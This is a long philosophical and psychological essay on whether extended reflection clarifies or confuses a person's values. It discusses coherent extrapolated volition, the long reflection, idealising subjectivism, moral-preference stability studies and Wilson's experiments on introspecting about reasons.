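# Does long reflection on one's values clarify them or confuse them?

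## What reflecting on values involves, and which proposals depend on it

Reflecting on values means thinking deliberately about what one cares about for its own sake, and how much each of those things should matter relative to the others. People do it when they choose a career, leave a religion, write a will or decide whether to have children. Some philosophers and AI researchers propose that what people would value after enough reflection should settle what is good for them, what a very powerful AI does, or what humanity does with the rest of the universe. Whether that is wise depends on what long reflection does to values. Some people come out of it with firmer and better ordered values, while others are less sure than when they started.

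An ordinary case shows how reflection can clarify values or confuse them. Suppose Nora wants to give away $50,000. A hospice in her town cared for her father and is short of money. A charity that hands out malaria bed nets would spend the money on some of the poorest families in the world. A third group works on preventing the worst pandemics, and most of the people it hopes to protect do not exist yet. Nora gives herself a month to think about whether she cares more about people near her, the worst off or future people.

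The month could go well. Nora might notice that she is drawn to the hospice out of gratitude for what its nurses did, and that she does not believe a dying man in her town matters more than a dying child in Malawi. She sends the nurses a letter with a small cheque and gives the rest to the malaria charity. She now knows better what she cares about and could explain it to someone else.

Or she could keep going and ask why distance in years should reduce how much a person matters if distance in miles does not. Future people may vastly outnumber the living, so the third group now seems to deserve everything. But many of those people will exist only if humanity survives, and Nora has no idea whether bringing happy people into existence is good or merely neutral. The conclusion also seems cold to her, which makes her doubt the step about miles that she was happy with a week ago. At the end of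 the month she has three options, no way to weigh them, and less trust in the gratitude she started with. She was as careful in this version as in the first, but she asked one more question.

### Values, facts and means

Much of what Nora does in that month is learning facts or choosing means, rather than reflecting on values. She learns a fact when she looks up how many nets $50,000 buys, and she chooses a means when she compares two malaria charities. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives an example that shows why such cases are easy. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. In an obvious sense Fred wants box B, and he would agree as soon as he saw where the diamond was, without any change in what he values.

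The line soon blurs outside such examples, partly because some of the facts are about the person. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve and has made up the explanation, but he also sincerely believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. If he learned this about himself, and his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had wanted. Nora's discovery about gratitude is a milder case. She too learned something true about her own motives, and what she wanted changed.

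Experience also blurs the line. An afternoon in a malaria ward might change how much Nora cares, even if she learns nothing there that she could not have read. An apparent value can also turn out to be a means. If she prefers local giving only because she can see where the money goes, a good audit of the distant charity ought to remove the preference. If it doesn't, nearness probably mattered to her for its own sake. The phrase "the worst off" mixes the two as well. Nora can learn from statistics who is poorest, who is sickest and who dies youngest, but she can't learn from them which of these she meant.

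Yudkowsky treats this as a matter of degree, which he calls "distance". At a short distance, people would readily agree with the conclusion once someone explained it, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument first, but would then find the conclusion obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, their present selves would find it incomprehensible. Hardly anyone disputes that thinking helps at short distance, so the disagreement about reflection concerns medium and long distances.

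### What there is to get right

Philosophers disagree about whether Nora can make a mistake here that is not about facts or means. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, there is a correct answer to how much future people count. Nora could find it by reflecting, but she could also finish her month calm and consistent with the wrong answer.

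Some serious thinkers of the past were confident in moral views that were wrong. Kant was an early advocate of universal democracy but also ranked the races by moral worth, as Wiblin and Harris (2018) note in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, their introduction to an interview with the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill's own example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery (quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, a collection by MichaelA, 2020). MacAskill concludes that people today probably hold views just as bad and should work harder to find them. Aristotle's example also shows that a lifetime of able reflection did not lead him to reject slavery.

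Anti-realists deny that there is any such independent truth, which makes it much less clear what Nora could be getting right. Lukas Gloor, himself an anti-realist, argues in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that people can be right or wrong about their idealised values, that is, what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed. This gives Nora something to be uncertain about only if there is a definite fact about what an idealised Nora would value, and Gloor doubts that there always is. She might feel just as torn with all the information in the world, or she might reach a firm view that would have been different had the reflection gone slightly differently. In either case her values are what Gloor calls under-defined, meaning that even a complete set of facts about her would not fix them uniquely. She would then have to form some of her values by committing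 to them, because there would be nothing to discover. Gloor thinks idealised values are partly discovered and partly made, and that people underrate how much is made.

Gloor compares the moral options to a landscape in fog. If the fog lifted to show a single unmistakable mountain, moral realism would be true. Gloor expects several mountains, each a complete and defensible way to spell out "doing good", much as marathon runners and sprinters are both fit but train for different physiques. In the second version of her month, Nora may be uncertain in a way that more thought would resolve, or she may already see several defensible options clearly and have no reason to prefer one. These feel much the same to her, which is a large part of why it is hard to know whether to keep reflecting.

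In a second interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill suggests a partial test for telling from the outside which picture is right. If there is a correct moral view, very well-informed people with a vast amount of time should converge on it, and if they didn't, MacAskill would grow more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter. Convergence would be weaker evidence that there is one, since people might also converge because they share a biology or a culture.

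For someone as undecided as Nora, the dispute matters less in practice than it seems to. A realist would tell her to keep looking for the answer, and Gloor would tell her that she has little to lose by looking. They would disagree about people who already have firm convictions and understand the alternatives. If realism is true, those convictions may be wrong, and reopening the question is how such people would find out. If it is false, they may lose something they care about by reopening the question, without arriving at a more correct view.

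### Three proposals that defer to reflection

According to the most general proposal, idealising subjectivism, something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after reflecting under ideal conditions. Philosophers have defended versions of this view for decades, and the name used here is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's, whom Gloor quotes. On this view, malaria nets are the better gift, for Nora, because her idealised self favours them, not because that self has detected that they are better. The view doesn't require anyone to build anything, but its defenders do have to say which conditions count as ideal. Gloor sketches one candidate, a comfortable house by a lake with a superintelligent adviser and unlimited time. The person inside can simulate conversations with historical figures, or rerun a copy of their younger self who met the same philosophers in a different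 order, and must eventually hand over a precise statement of what they value. This assumes that the process ends, and that the same person would reach roughly the same values if it ran again.

Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal for what to do with a superintelligent AI, made by Yudkowsky in 2004 at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI would work out what humanity would want under four changes and act on the result. People would know more, as when Fred, who wants a diamond, learns where it is. They would think faster and better. They would be more like the people they wish they were, so if Fred wishes he didn't hate Steve, that hatred would drop out. And they would have developed in one another's company, since a person who reflects alone in a padded cell is a poor guide to what that person would become. The AI would act only where the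 resulting wishes agree, taking into account their strength and clarity as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the idealised wishes to count for more when they forbid an action than when they call for one. If people's distant future selves attached huge value to cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow, that would be a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake but a decent reason not to destroy the cheesecake there is. In a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the idealised people know everything the AI knows, consider all the arguments and understand themselves perfectly. Both versions assume that reflection brings people's wishes together on at least some things that matter. Yudkowsky did not take this for granted. If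 the wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was to stop and the attempt was to fail visibly and safely. The result was not meant to be final either, because the AI would first ask what humanity would want in place of this procedure.

In the long reflection, living people do the reflecting that the other two proposals assign to imagined people. Its main proponents are MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord. In the 2018 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, MacAskill described a world that cuts the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then spends perhaps 10,000 years working out what is of value, with perhaps 10 billion people taking part, before it commits to anything like settling the stars. MacAskill compares this to a person thinking before choosing a career, because 10,000 years is like a few minutes when the future lasts billions of years. Proposed lengths vary widely,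 and a reference entry titled *long reflection* collects figures from "centuries (or more)" to a million years. AI systems could supply arguments and new experiences, but MacAskill wanted people to make the judgments, at least at first, and did not want anyone to fix a moral method in advance. The proposal has since become less specific. According to the blog essay *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord did not intend an exact plan, and AI might fit the work of a thousand years into a few. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one possible form of something broader, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. All these versions assume that, with time and safety, better arguments tend to win, and that people will either agree or strike a bargain they can accept.

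### Two simple answers

The first simple answer is that reflection clarifies values, so that people who think longer and know more end up with values that are firmer, better ordered and closer to the truth, or at least to what they cared about all along. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that careful thought generally improves decisions, whether or not morality is objective, and that if people had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. It also argues that people who doubt more reflection would help should probably want less of it than there is now, since it would be a coincidence if today's amount were exactly right. This challenge is weaker than it looks, because someone can consistently believe that a month of thought would help Nora and that ten years would ruin her judgment.

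The second simple answer is that reflection confuses people, either because it removes convictions faster than it replaces them or because it replaces them with conclusions that rest on long chains of argument nobody can check. A reader commenting on the same essay explains the second worry. Every step of reasoning may contain an error, so the more steps people take before they test themselves against the world, the more likely they are to make a bad mistake. If each step is 95% likely to be sound, independently of the others, a chain of twenty steps is sound about 36% of the time. This is a worry about error rather than confusion, since people can be wrong without feeling confused, but it is a serious one for values because it is unclear what testing them against the world would even involve.

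If reflection clarifies people's values, the three proposals are sound in principle and the open problems are practical, such as how to build the AI or how to stop people from settling the stars early. Nora should then hold on to her money until she has thought more, unless waiting would do too much harm.

If reflection confuses people's values, it undermines some proposals more than others. Idealising subjectivism is probably weakened most, because it has no other standard. If an idealised Nora cannot decide, there is nothing for the actual Nora to be right about. Coherent extrapolated volition would, in theory, shut down harmlessly and leave humanity without the guidance it wanted. The long reflection could still end in a compromise, with different parts of civilisation pursuing different values. The main loss would be the time spent, along with any harm that occurred in the meantime.

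Reflection could also clarify two people's values while driving them apart. Suppose Nora has a brother with $50,000 of his own. After a year of thought, she firmly favours future people and he firmly favours the hospice, and neither would change their mind however often they reconsidered. This is compatible with idealising subjectivism, which ties what is valuable to each person separately. But an AI built to carry out coherent extrapolated volition would find two clear, strong, opposing wishes, and if the rest of humanity split the same way, it would have no shared wish to act on.

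## Deciding what would count as clarity or confusion

Nora could finish her month and say she finally knows what she values, while her brother points out that she has changed her mind about the hospice every weekend. Both could be right, because she is describing a feeling and he is describing how stable her choices are. People use the word "clear" for both, and for at least four other things. Reflection can improve some of these while making others worse.

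| Kind of clarity | What it means | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt clarity | The person's own sense of knowing what they value | Ask how well they know it, from 0 to 100 |
| Determinacy | How far their values settle a given choice one way | Ask for the smallest and largest share of $50,000 they could defend giving to one cause; a narrow range means high determinacy |
| Consistency | Their principles and choices do not contradict one another | Offer options in pairs and look for circles, such as hospice over nets, nets over pandemics, pandemics over hospice |
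| Stability over time | They answer the same question the same way later, if no relevant fact has changed | Repeat the question in disguise and count the matches |
| Agreement across runs | They would reach the same values if they reflected again from the same start, with small changes along the way | Give similar people the same material in different orders and compare where they end up |
| Satisfaction with later choices | Looking back, they are content with what they did because of their values | Ask months after the decision, and check whether they have tried to reverse it |

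Consistency and determinacy are easy to mix up because conflicts between values reduce both. But Nora could become consistent by giving up principles until none were left to conflict, and she would then have no idea where to send the money.

Stability is also different from agreement across runs, which means that a person would reach the same values if she reflected again from the same starting point. A woman may hold the same values for forty years, but she might have held quite different ones just as steadily if she had read her first two books on ethics in the opposite order. Nobody can repeat their reflection from the same starting point, so researchers have to compare groups of people instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people start with similar views and a coin flip decides which of two essays each person reads first. If 70% of one group end up favouring future people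 and only 40% of the other do, the order decided the outcome for at least roughly 30% of them. The true share could be higher, since the order may have moved some people in the opposite direction, hiding part of its effect in the group totals.

### How far the measures come apart

Psychologists have compared several of these measures for people's sense of who they are, which is close to their values but not the same. They usually use a questionnaire of 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. UBC Sauder's *Self-Concept Clarity (SCC)*, a reference page on the questionnaire, defines what it measures as self-beliefs that are clear, confident, internally consistent and stable. This definition combines felt clarity with consistency and stability.

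Different measures of self-concept clarity are only weakly related. *Structure and Validity of Self-Concept Clarity Measures* (DeMarree and Bobrowski, 2017) reports data on 347 people who completed the questionnaire and five other measures that researchers had used for clarity. These were how certain people were when they rated their own traits, how extreme the ratings were, how fast they answered, how wide a range of ratings they found plausible, and how consistent their answers about opposite traits were. The median correlation between pairs of the six measures was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between the questionnaire and consistency was 0.07, so people who said they had a clear sense of themselves were hardly more consistent than anyone else.

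Some of this is measurement error, since how fast someone answers depends partly on how fast they read. An earlier study by the questionnaire's designers had also found a stronger link with consistency, of 0.31. But when DeMarree and Bobrowski statistically removed the quirks of each measure, they still found at least three separate things. The questionnaire correlated much more strongly with self-esteem, at 0.59, so someone who comes home from a retreat liking themselves better may report more clarity whether or not their values have become clearer. Consistency is a flawed measure too, because people from East Asian cultures tend to accept more contradiction in how they see themselves. They may do so with confidence, in which case contradiction is a poor sign of confusion.

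For stability there are figures on moral choices themselves. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people judged 60 such pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The score for each person and pair was:

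stability = times the person gave their more frequent answer ÷ times they saw the pair

Stability cannot fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin at all 20 appearances of a pair would average about 59%. Average stability was 99% or more on three easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% on three controversial pairs.

On one of the controversial pairs, answers split 53 to 47 across the group, yet the average participant gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly steady views, and a group can be deeply divided without its members being confused. Participants also seemed content with their answers when they gave them. They could change each answer after choosing it, but did so in under 2% of cases, even on pairs where 12 to 14% of their answers departed from their usual one. Feeling at ease when choosing,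 which doctors can measure in patients with the decisional conflict scale, evidently does not guarantee the same answer next week.

Stability can also rise for a bad reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions. They did so because developers train AI systems on such choices and usually collect them only once. Answers to a repeated pair changed 6 to 20% of the time on average, more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. People who took longer over the repeated pairs were slightly less stable, even after allowing for how difficult they found the choices. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight that person gave each fact about the patients.

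The steadiest participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Perhaps they had worked out what mattered to them, or perhaps they were tired and had stopped weighing the rest. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because choices do not reveal people's reasons. Among the least steady participants, models trained on one session usually predicted answers less accurately the later the session. Constant carelessness would not explain this decline, because it would make answers about equally hard to predict in every later session. The decline suggests that their priorities were drifting, though growing boredom might have the same effect.

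Interviews can supply some of the missing reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of the same kind of choice, some people changed their view of what was relevant while explaining it. Two changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count. Another came to treat the hours a patient could work after the transplant as a sign of the patient's future quality of life. A survey would record such a change as an unstable preference, but the person had arguably found out what they cared about.

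### Under-defined values

A low score on these measures may mean that someone has not yet found their values, or that their values are under-defined, so there is nothing definite to find. According to *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, values are under-defined either because no answer stands out after reflection or because a different answer would stand out in each run of the reflection.

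A person whose reflection produces no answer feels confused and scores low on felt clarity and determinacy. A person whose answer depends on the run of reflection feels successful, because they are sure of their values, can act on them and may keep them for life. People who judge their reflection by how it feels will therefore miss this second problem, which shows up only as poor agreement across runs.

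Gloor's example of where our values stop giving answers is the ethics of creating people. For a fixed group, "give people what they want" is a good first account of what it means to help them. It stops working when the choice also decides how many people will exist and who they will be. Some possible people would be happy and grateful to exist, while others would be happy but would not have minded never being born. That principle gives no guidance on whose attitude to plan for, and puzzles such as the mere addition paradox arise here too. Gloor observes that thoughtful people have strong, conflicting intuitions about these questions, and doubts that any new argument will get them all to agree.

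Under-definedness comes in degrees, and much of it is harmless. If Nora put 55% of the weight on future people after one run of reflection and 60% after another, she might well send the money to the same place. Gloor thinks under-definedness becomes a problem only if people would have reasoned differently had they known about it. For example, someone might avoid forming convictions for years because they assume a correct answer will eventually turn up. People who know their values may stay under-defined, and do not mind, have made no mistake.

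### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky allowed for confused wishes as early as 2004, in his paper on coherent extrapolated volition. An AI that tried to work out what people would want under idealised conditions would need to know how far to trust its answer. He proposes three rough quantities for this, which he calls ad hoc.

Spread is how unpredictable the idealised wish is. Fred's wish has spread if the most anyone can predict is a 30% chance that he will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Distance, already described, also includes how firm the steps leading to the idealised wish are.

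Spread resembles poor agreement across runs, but it covers more. It includes wishes that depend on pure chance and wishes that depend on something fixed that the AI does not know or cannot compute. In the second case, Fred's values may be perfectly definite, and only the AI is uncertain. Muddle is close to inconsistency. Neither spread nor muddle quite fits someone who would be calmly torn between the same two options in every run, which is Gloor's first kind of under-definedness. That indecision is easy to predict and involves no contradiction. Distance is not a lack of clarity, since an idealised wish could be definite, consistent and stable but still incomprehensible to the person it belongs to.

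Spread can fall or rise as people become more like the people they wish they were. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone can't decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may carry that doubt into hundreds of other decisions. Muddled opposition would have less power to block what others want, so people whose reflection led them into contradictions would lose influence over the outcome, even if they understood the question better than people with simple and settled views.

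### Ann and Ben

The numbers in this example are invented. Ann and Ben each spend a year thinking about how to rank Nora's three causes. Before the year and again after it, each ranks the causes ten times over two weeks and says how sure they are of the ranking.

| | How sure, before | How sure, after | Rankings that match their usual one, before | Rankings that match their usual one, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
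| Ann | 80% | 50% | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Ben | 50% | 80% | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Ann has become clearer if clarity means stability, but apparently less clear if it means felt clarity. The opposite is true of Ben. A lawyer drawing up a will would prefer Ann as a client because she will probably give the same instructions next month. Ben would defend his ranking more confidently but is more likely to replace it.

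Ann's lower certainty may not be a loss. If she meant it as a forecast of how often she would give the same answer, she was overconfident before and is too modest now. Or perhaps she knows what she thinks, but has learned that many thoughtful people reject it and so is only half sure that it is right. It would help to ask her separately how sure she is that this is her view and how sure she is that the view is correct. If only her certainty that it is correct has fallen, her felt clarity is intact.

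The kidney studies give a rough benchmark for the matches. Ranking three causes takes three choices between pairs. If each choice came out the usual way 87% of the time, as in the controversial kidney cases, and the choices were independent, the whole ranking would match about 66% of the time (0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87). By that standard, Ann started out ordinary and became unusually steady, while Ben was unusually steady at first and only fell to ordinary.

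Ten rankings are also weak evidence. If Ann's true rate had been 75% all along, she would still show a rise of three or more by chance about one time in ten. With 40 rankings in each round, a rise from 24 to 36 would happen by chance less than one time in 500.

Neither of them has shown whether separate runs would agree. All of Ann's later rankings follow the same year of reading and conversation. If the year had begun with a different book, she might now repeat a different ranking nine times in ten.

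### Conflict revealed and outlooks destroyed

Reflection may have shown Ben a conflict that he always had. Perhaps he believed both that he owed most to people near him and that every life counts the same, and this caused him no trouble because usually only one of these beliefs came to mind. Or reflection may have undermined a rule that had worked for him. Perhaps he had followed a simple rule, to look after the place he lives in, and was happy with how it had guided his giving for thirty years. A year of argument then convinced him that the rule had no foundation, and gave him nothing to replace it.

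Ben's nine matching rankings at the start support the second story but do not prove it, because people can hold a conflict without feeling it. In *Thinking and Caring About Cognitive Inconsistency*, Newby-Clark, McGregor and Zanna measured people's conflicting evaluations of capital punishment and abortion separately from the unpleasant feeling of being torn. The two were most strongly correlated when both sides of the conflict came to mind quickly and at about the same speed. A year of reflection probably brings both sides of a question to mind in this way, so it could make Ben feel much more torn without adding any new conflict.

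Telling the two stories apart would take measurements from before the reflection began. Someone could ask Ben to rate what is good about each cause while ignoring what is bad about it, and then the reverse. They could also give him varied choices, including unfamiliar ones where nearness and numbers favor different options, and word each choice in several ways. If the conflict was already there, he would give high ratings on both sides, and his choices would shift depending on which consideration the wording brought up. After the year he would feel worse, but his choices on the same set would be about as inconsistent as before. If reflection destroyed a workable outlook, his early ratings would be lopsided and his choices would hold up under different wordings. Afterwards he would be unable to settle cases he used to settle easily.

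Asking Ben afterwards is a poor substitute for measuring beforehand, because someone who now sees a conflict may well remember it as having always been there. Without an earlier measurement, his old decisions are better evidence: which causes he gave to, whether he ever reversed himself, and whether he complained about the results at the time.

Both accounts can be true of the same person. Ben's rule might handle every gift he is likely to make and still contradict his other beliefs once he applies it to people who do not exist yet. Reflection would then have revealed a real conflict and also deprived him of a rule that worked. How much he has lost depends on whether he can still use the rule where it works. If he goes on giving to the hospice, is content with that a year later, and can say which cases the rule does not cover, he has lost much less than his scattered rankings suggest.

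## Asking yourself why: experiments on examining one's reasons

Many people who reflect on their values begin by asking themselves why they feel as they do. When Nora asked herself why the hospice appealed to her, the answer she found was gratitude. It felt like a discovery, but if she had thought instead of how well the hospice is run, she might have found that just as convincing. Since the 1980s, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues have run experiments on what happens to people's preferences when they list their reasons for them.

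Wilson's explanation assumes that people often like or dislike something without knowing why. In a well-known 1977 demonstration, Richard Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of several pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, and shoppers tended to pick the one furthest to the right, but they explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual conclusion that introspection about decisions is untrustworthy. It argues that people who draw this conclusion have misidentified what the introspection was supposed to be about. Wilson's explanation depends only on the weaker claim that people sometimes cannot name everything that causes a feeling.

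Suppose someone likes a Monet painting of a haystack at first sight. When asked why, they think of reasons that are easy to put into words and sound sensible. Perhaps some of the colours are unpleasant, and a haystack is a dull subject. They assume these thoughts are representative of what they think of the painting, conclude that they don't like it much, and buy something else. A few weeks later, when they have stopped listing reasons, their old taste returns and they wish they had bought the Monet.

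On this account, asking why is more like guessing at an attitude from incomplete evidence than uncovering one that was already there. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, add that people do not notice the evidence is incomplete, so they think they have held the new attitude all along.

*Intuition versus Deliberation* (Dijkstra, 2012) describes a 1995 experiment that tested the first part of this directly. Wilson and two colleagues gave people a description of someone and asked how much they liked the person and how suitable the person was for social work. They presented either the favourable or the unfavourable facts twice, which made those facts easier to recall but no more important. People who analysed their reasons gave ratings more in line with the repeated facts than people who did not.

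### The poster study

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues reported the fullest test of the whole sequence in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993). They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". They randomly assigned 22 of the women to write down why they liked or disliked each poster, and told these women they would not have to hand it in. The other 21 wrote about their degree subject and career plans.

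All the women then rated the posters from 1 to 9. The controls gave the art posters about 7 on average and the humorous ones 3.9, while the women who had given reasons gave them about 6 and 5.5. The experimenter then surprised each woman by telling her she could take a poster home, and left the room while she chose. Twenty of the 21 controls took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 women who had given reasons.

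The lists of reasons fit Wilson's explanation. On average, the women listed 1.95 things they liked about each humorous poster and 0.92 they disliked. For the art posters, the averages were much closer, at 1.59 and 1.20. It is apparently easier to say what is good about a funny cat than about a Monet. A research assistant judged the attitude each woman's reasons implied, and these judgments correlated at 0.93 on average with the ratings the women then gave.

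About 25 days later, another experimenter reached 40 of the women by phone. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up, and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a scale combining their answers, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, the controls averaged 0.26 and the women who had given reasons averaged −0.26.

When they chose, these women had no sign that they would later be less satisfied. They had rated the poster they took slightly higher than the controls had rated theirs, and their ratings were spread just as widely across the five posters. Wilson and colleagues report that in several earlier studies, people who analysed their reasons were no less confident in their preferences. In another experiment, Wilson and Suzanne LaFleur found that people who analysed their reasons for acting in a certain way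 became more confident that they would do so, but worse at predicting whether they would. So examining one's reasons can leave people feeling as clear about their preferences as before, or clearer, while making those preferences less stable and less satisfying to act on.

The study is small, though. If only two more of the women who gave reasons had taken an art poster, the difference in choices would no longer have been statistically significant. The explanation also fits the later dissatisfaction less well than it fits the choices. If people regret a choice because their old taste has returned, the women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster should be dissatisfied, but those who gave reasons and took an art poster should not. The six women the experimenters reached who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster were the least satisfied, at −0.45. But the 14 who had given reasons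 and taken an art poster scored −0.10, against 0.23 for controls with the same kind of poster. By these averages, those 14 women accounted for roughly half of the overall gap in satisfaction. Wilson and colleagues warn that such comparisons are unreliable, since the women sorted themselves into these groups and some of the groups are tiny. Still, the evidence that listing reasons lowered satisfaction is stronger than the evidence that it did so because an old attitude came back.

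Giving reasons seemed to have less effect on people who knew more about art. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons rated the art posters 5.56, against 7.39 for controls. Among those who had taken more, the ratings were 6.50 and 6.25. Satisfaction showed the same pattern. The interaction between knowledge and giving reasons was not statistically significant on either measure, but Wilson and two colleagues had found a similar pattern for political attitudes in 1989. They proposed that people who know a subject well have mostly consistent beliefs about it, so whichever ones come to mind will imply roughly the attitude they already had.

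### Jams and courses

Wilson had earlier judged preferences by a different standard, agreement with experts. In the first of two experiments in *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams. The jams had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th of 45 in a consumer magazine, based on ratings by seven trained tasters, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's guide to the method, *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*. After tasting, half the students listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam, while the controls listed their reasons for choosing their degree subject. Then everyone rated the jams. The average correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for the controls and 0.11 for those who had listed reasons about the jams.

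In a larger second experiment with higher stakes, Wilson and Schooler gave 243 students information about nine psychology courses they could take. One group just read it. Another wrote down reasons for and against taking each course, and a third stopped at each piece of information to rate how it affected their interest. The experts this time were students who had already taken the courses. Both kinds of introspection made the students' choices agree less with the experts' opinions.

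According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of the paper, rating every piece of information did more damage than listing reasons. It also seems to have affected people differently. Every course has good and bad points, and people who had considered all of them saw less difference between the courses. This is closer to what happened to Nora in the second version of her month, when she gave weight to so many considerations that no option stood out, rather than being swayed by one misleading reason.

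Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for judging a preference, especially one about jam. Wilson and colleagues concede this in the poster paper, where they ask what harm there is in preferring a brand that experts do not, and this is why they measured satisfaction in that study. The problem is worse for values, because there are no accepted experts on how much future people matter.

### Too much thinking or too little

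The title of the 1991 paper suggests that the students who introspected thought too much. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little?*, ran a modified version of the course experiment and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Their participants read about six courses, said how likely they were to take each, and later listed their thoughts. Those who had introspected listed fewer thoughts than the controls, and fewer of their thoughts concerned the important facts. Introspection seems to have used up attention that the controls spent on the courses. The participants who introspected also said they had not weighted the information as they should have, so they probably had not deliberately adopted new and better priorities.

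This suggests that people reflecting on their values may not need to think less if they focus on the things they care about instead of their reasons for caring. Someone who spends an evening reading about malaria and noticing what moves her may learn more about what she values than someone who spends it asking why she cares about malaria.

In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, who are sceptical of most claims about the unconscious mind, raise two objections to the jam study. First, students who had just written down reasons may have made their ratings match them because they expected someone to check. Second, the students tasted all the jams before writing anything, so they may have relied on a blurred memory of the taste. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave their reasons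 straight after each jam, and they agreed with the experts more closely. Newell and Shanks acknowledge that five people are too few to prove anything.

The objections have less force against the poster study. The women faced the posters while they wrote, the experimenter threw away their lists of reasons, and each woman chose her poster alone. A wish to look consistent could still have shaped the ratings, but it does not easily explain why the women who listed reasons were less happy with their posters three weeks later.

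Other researchers have found similar effects with different materials. Dijkstra lists studies in which deliberation or giving reasons made people worse at judging Olympic dives, predicting basketball games and detecting lies. In *Deliberation versus intuition* (2012), intuitive judgments of the quality of modern paintings were more accurate than reasoned ones, apparently because deliberation draws attention to details and away from the whole. But not every study has found this effect. In *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (2009), Thorsteinson and Withrow gave 153 students 15 facts about each of four apartments. One group then spent four minutes listing reasons for and against each apartment, and rated the apartments about the same as everyone else did.

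This failure may have more to do with the apartment task than with the effect of examining one's reasons. The students received every fact in words, and the best apartment was the one with the most good features, so little that mattered was hard to express. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) compared two types of task within one study. Explicit reasoning made people's judgments worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one.

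None of these studies repeats the poster or jam experiment exactly, and there seems to be no large direct replication of either. That is a serious gap for such famous results, since striking effects found in small studies often fail to appear in larger replications. A related idea, that people make better complex decisions if they are distracted and decide unconsciously, has not held up well. In an early study, 60% of people chose the best of four cars after a distraction, compared with only 25% after deliberating. When a Dutch team later tested almost 400 people under many conditions, about 60% chose the best option however they had thought about it.

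In *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, a review of Newell and Shanks's book, Dewey objects that they treat missing evidence for unconscious processes as evidence that there are none. Whoever is right, a list of reasons that Nora writes in ten minutes may leave out most of what draws her to the hospice, even if she could in principle report all of it.

### Surer without learning anything

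In the poster study, thinking moved people away from their starting point, but it can also push them further in the direction they already leaned. In an experiment that Abraham Tesser and Orin Sadler published in 1973, people heard a recording of a supposed partner who came across as either likeable or unpleasant. Some then had time to think about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Those who had time to think liked the likeable partner more than the distracted people did, and disliked the unpleasant one more, even though nobody had received any new information.

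Tesser argued that people rely on a ready-made picture of what such a person is like. They think of further things that fit the picture and explain away whatever doesn't. They take a pause in the recording as thoughtful if the person is likeable and cold if the person is unpleasant. Tesser also argued that the drift is weaker when people have the thing itself in front of them, because it limits what they can imagine about it. That limit is missing when someone thinks about people who will live in a thousand years.

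This seems to conflict with the course experiment, where considering more information made people's judgments less extreme. The results may differ because of how well the thoughts fit together. Thoughts that come from a single picture all add to the same conclusion, while thoughts that come from a list of separate merits and drawbacks tend to offset one another. Two people could therefore think about a question for equally long, and one could end up with an extreme view while the other couldn't decide.

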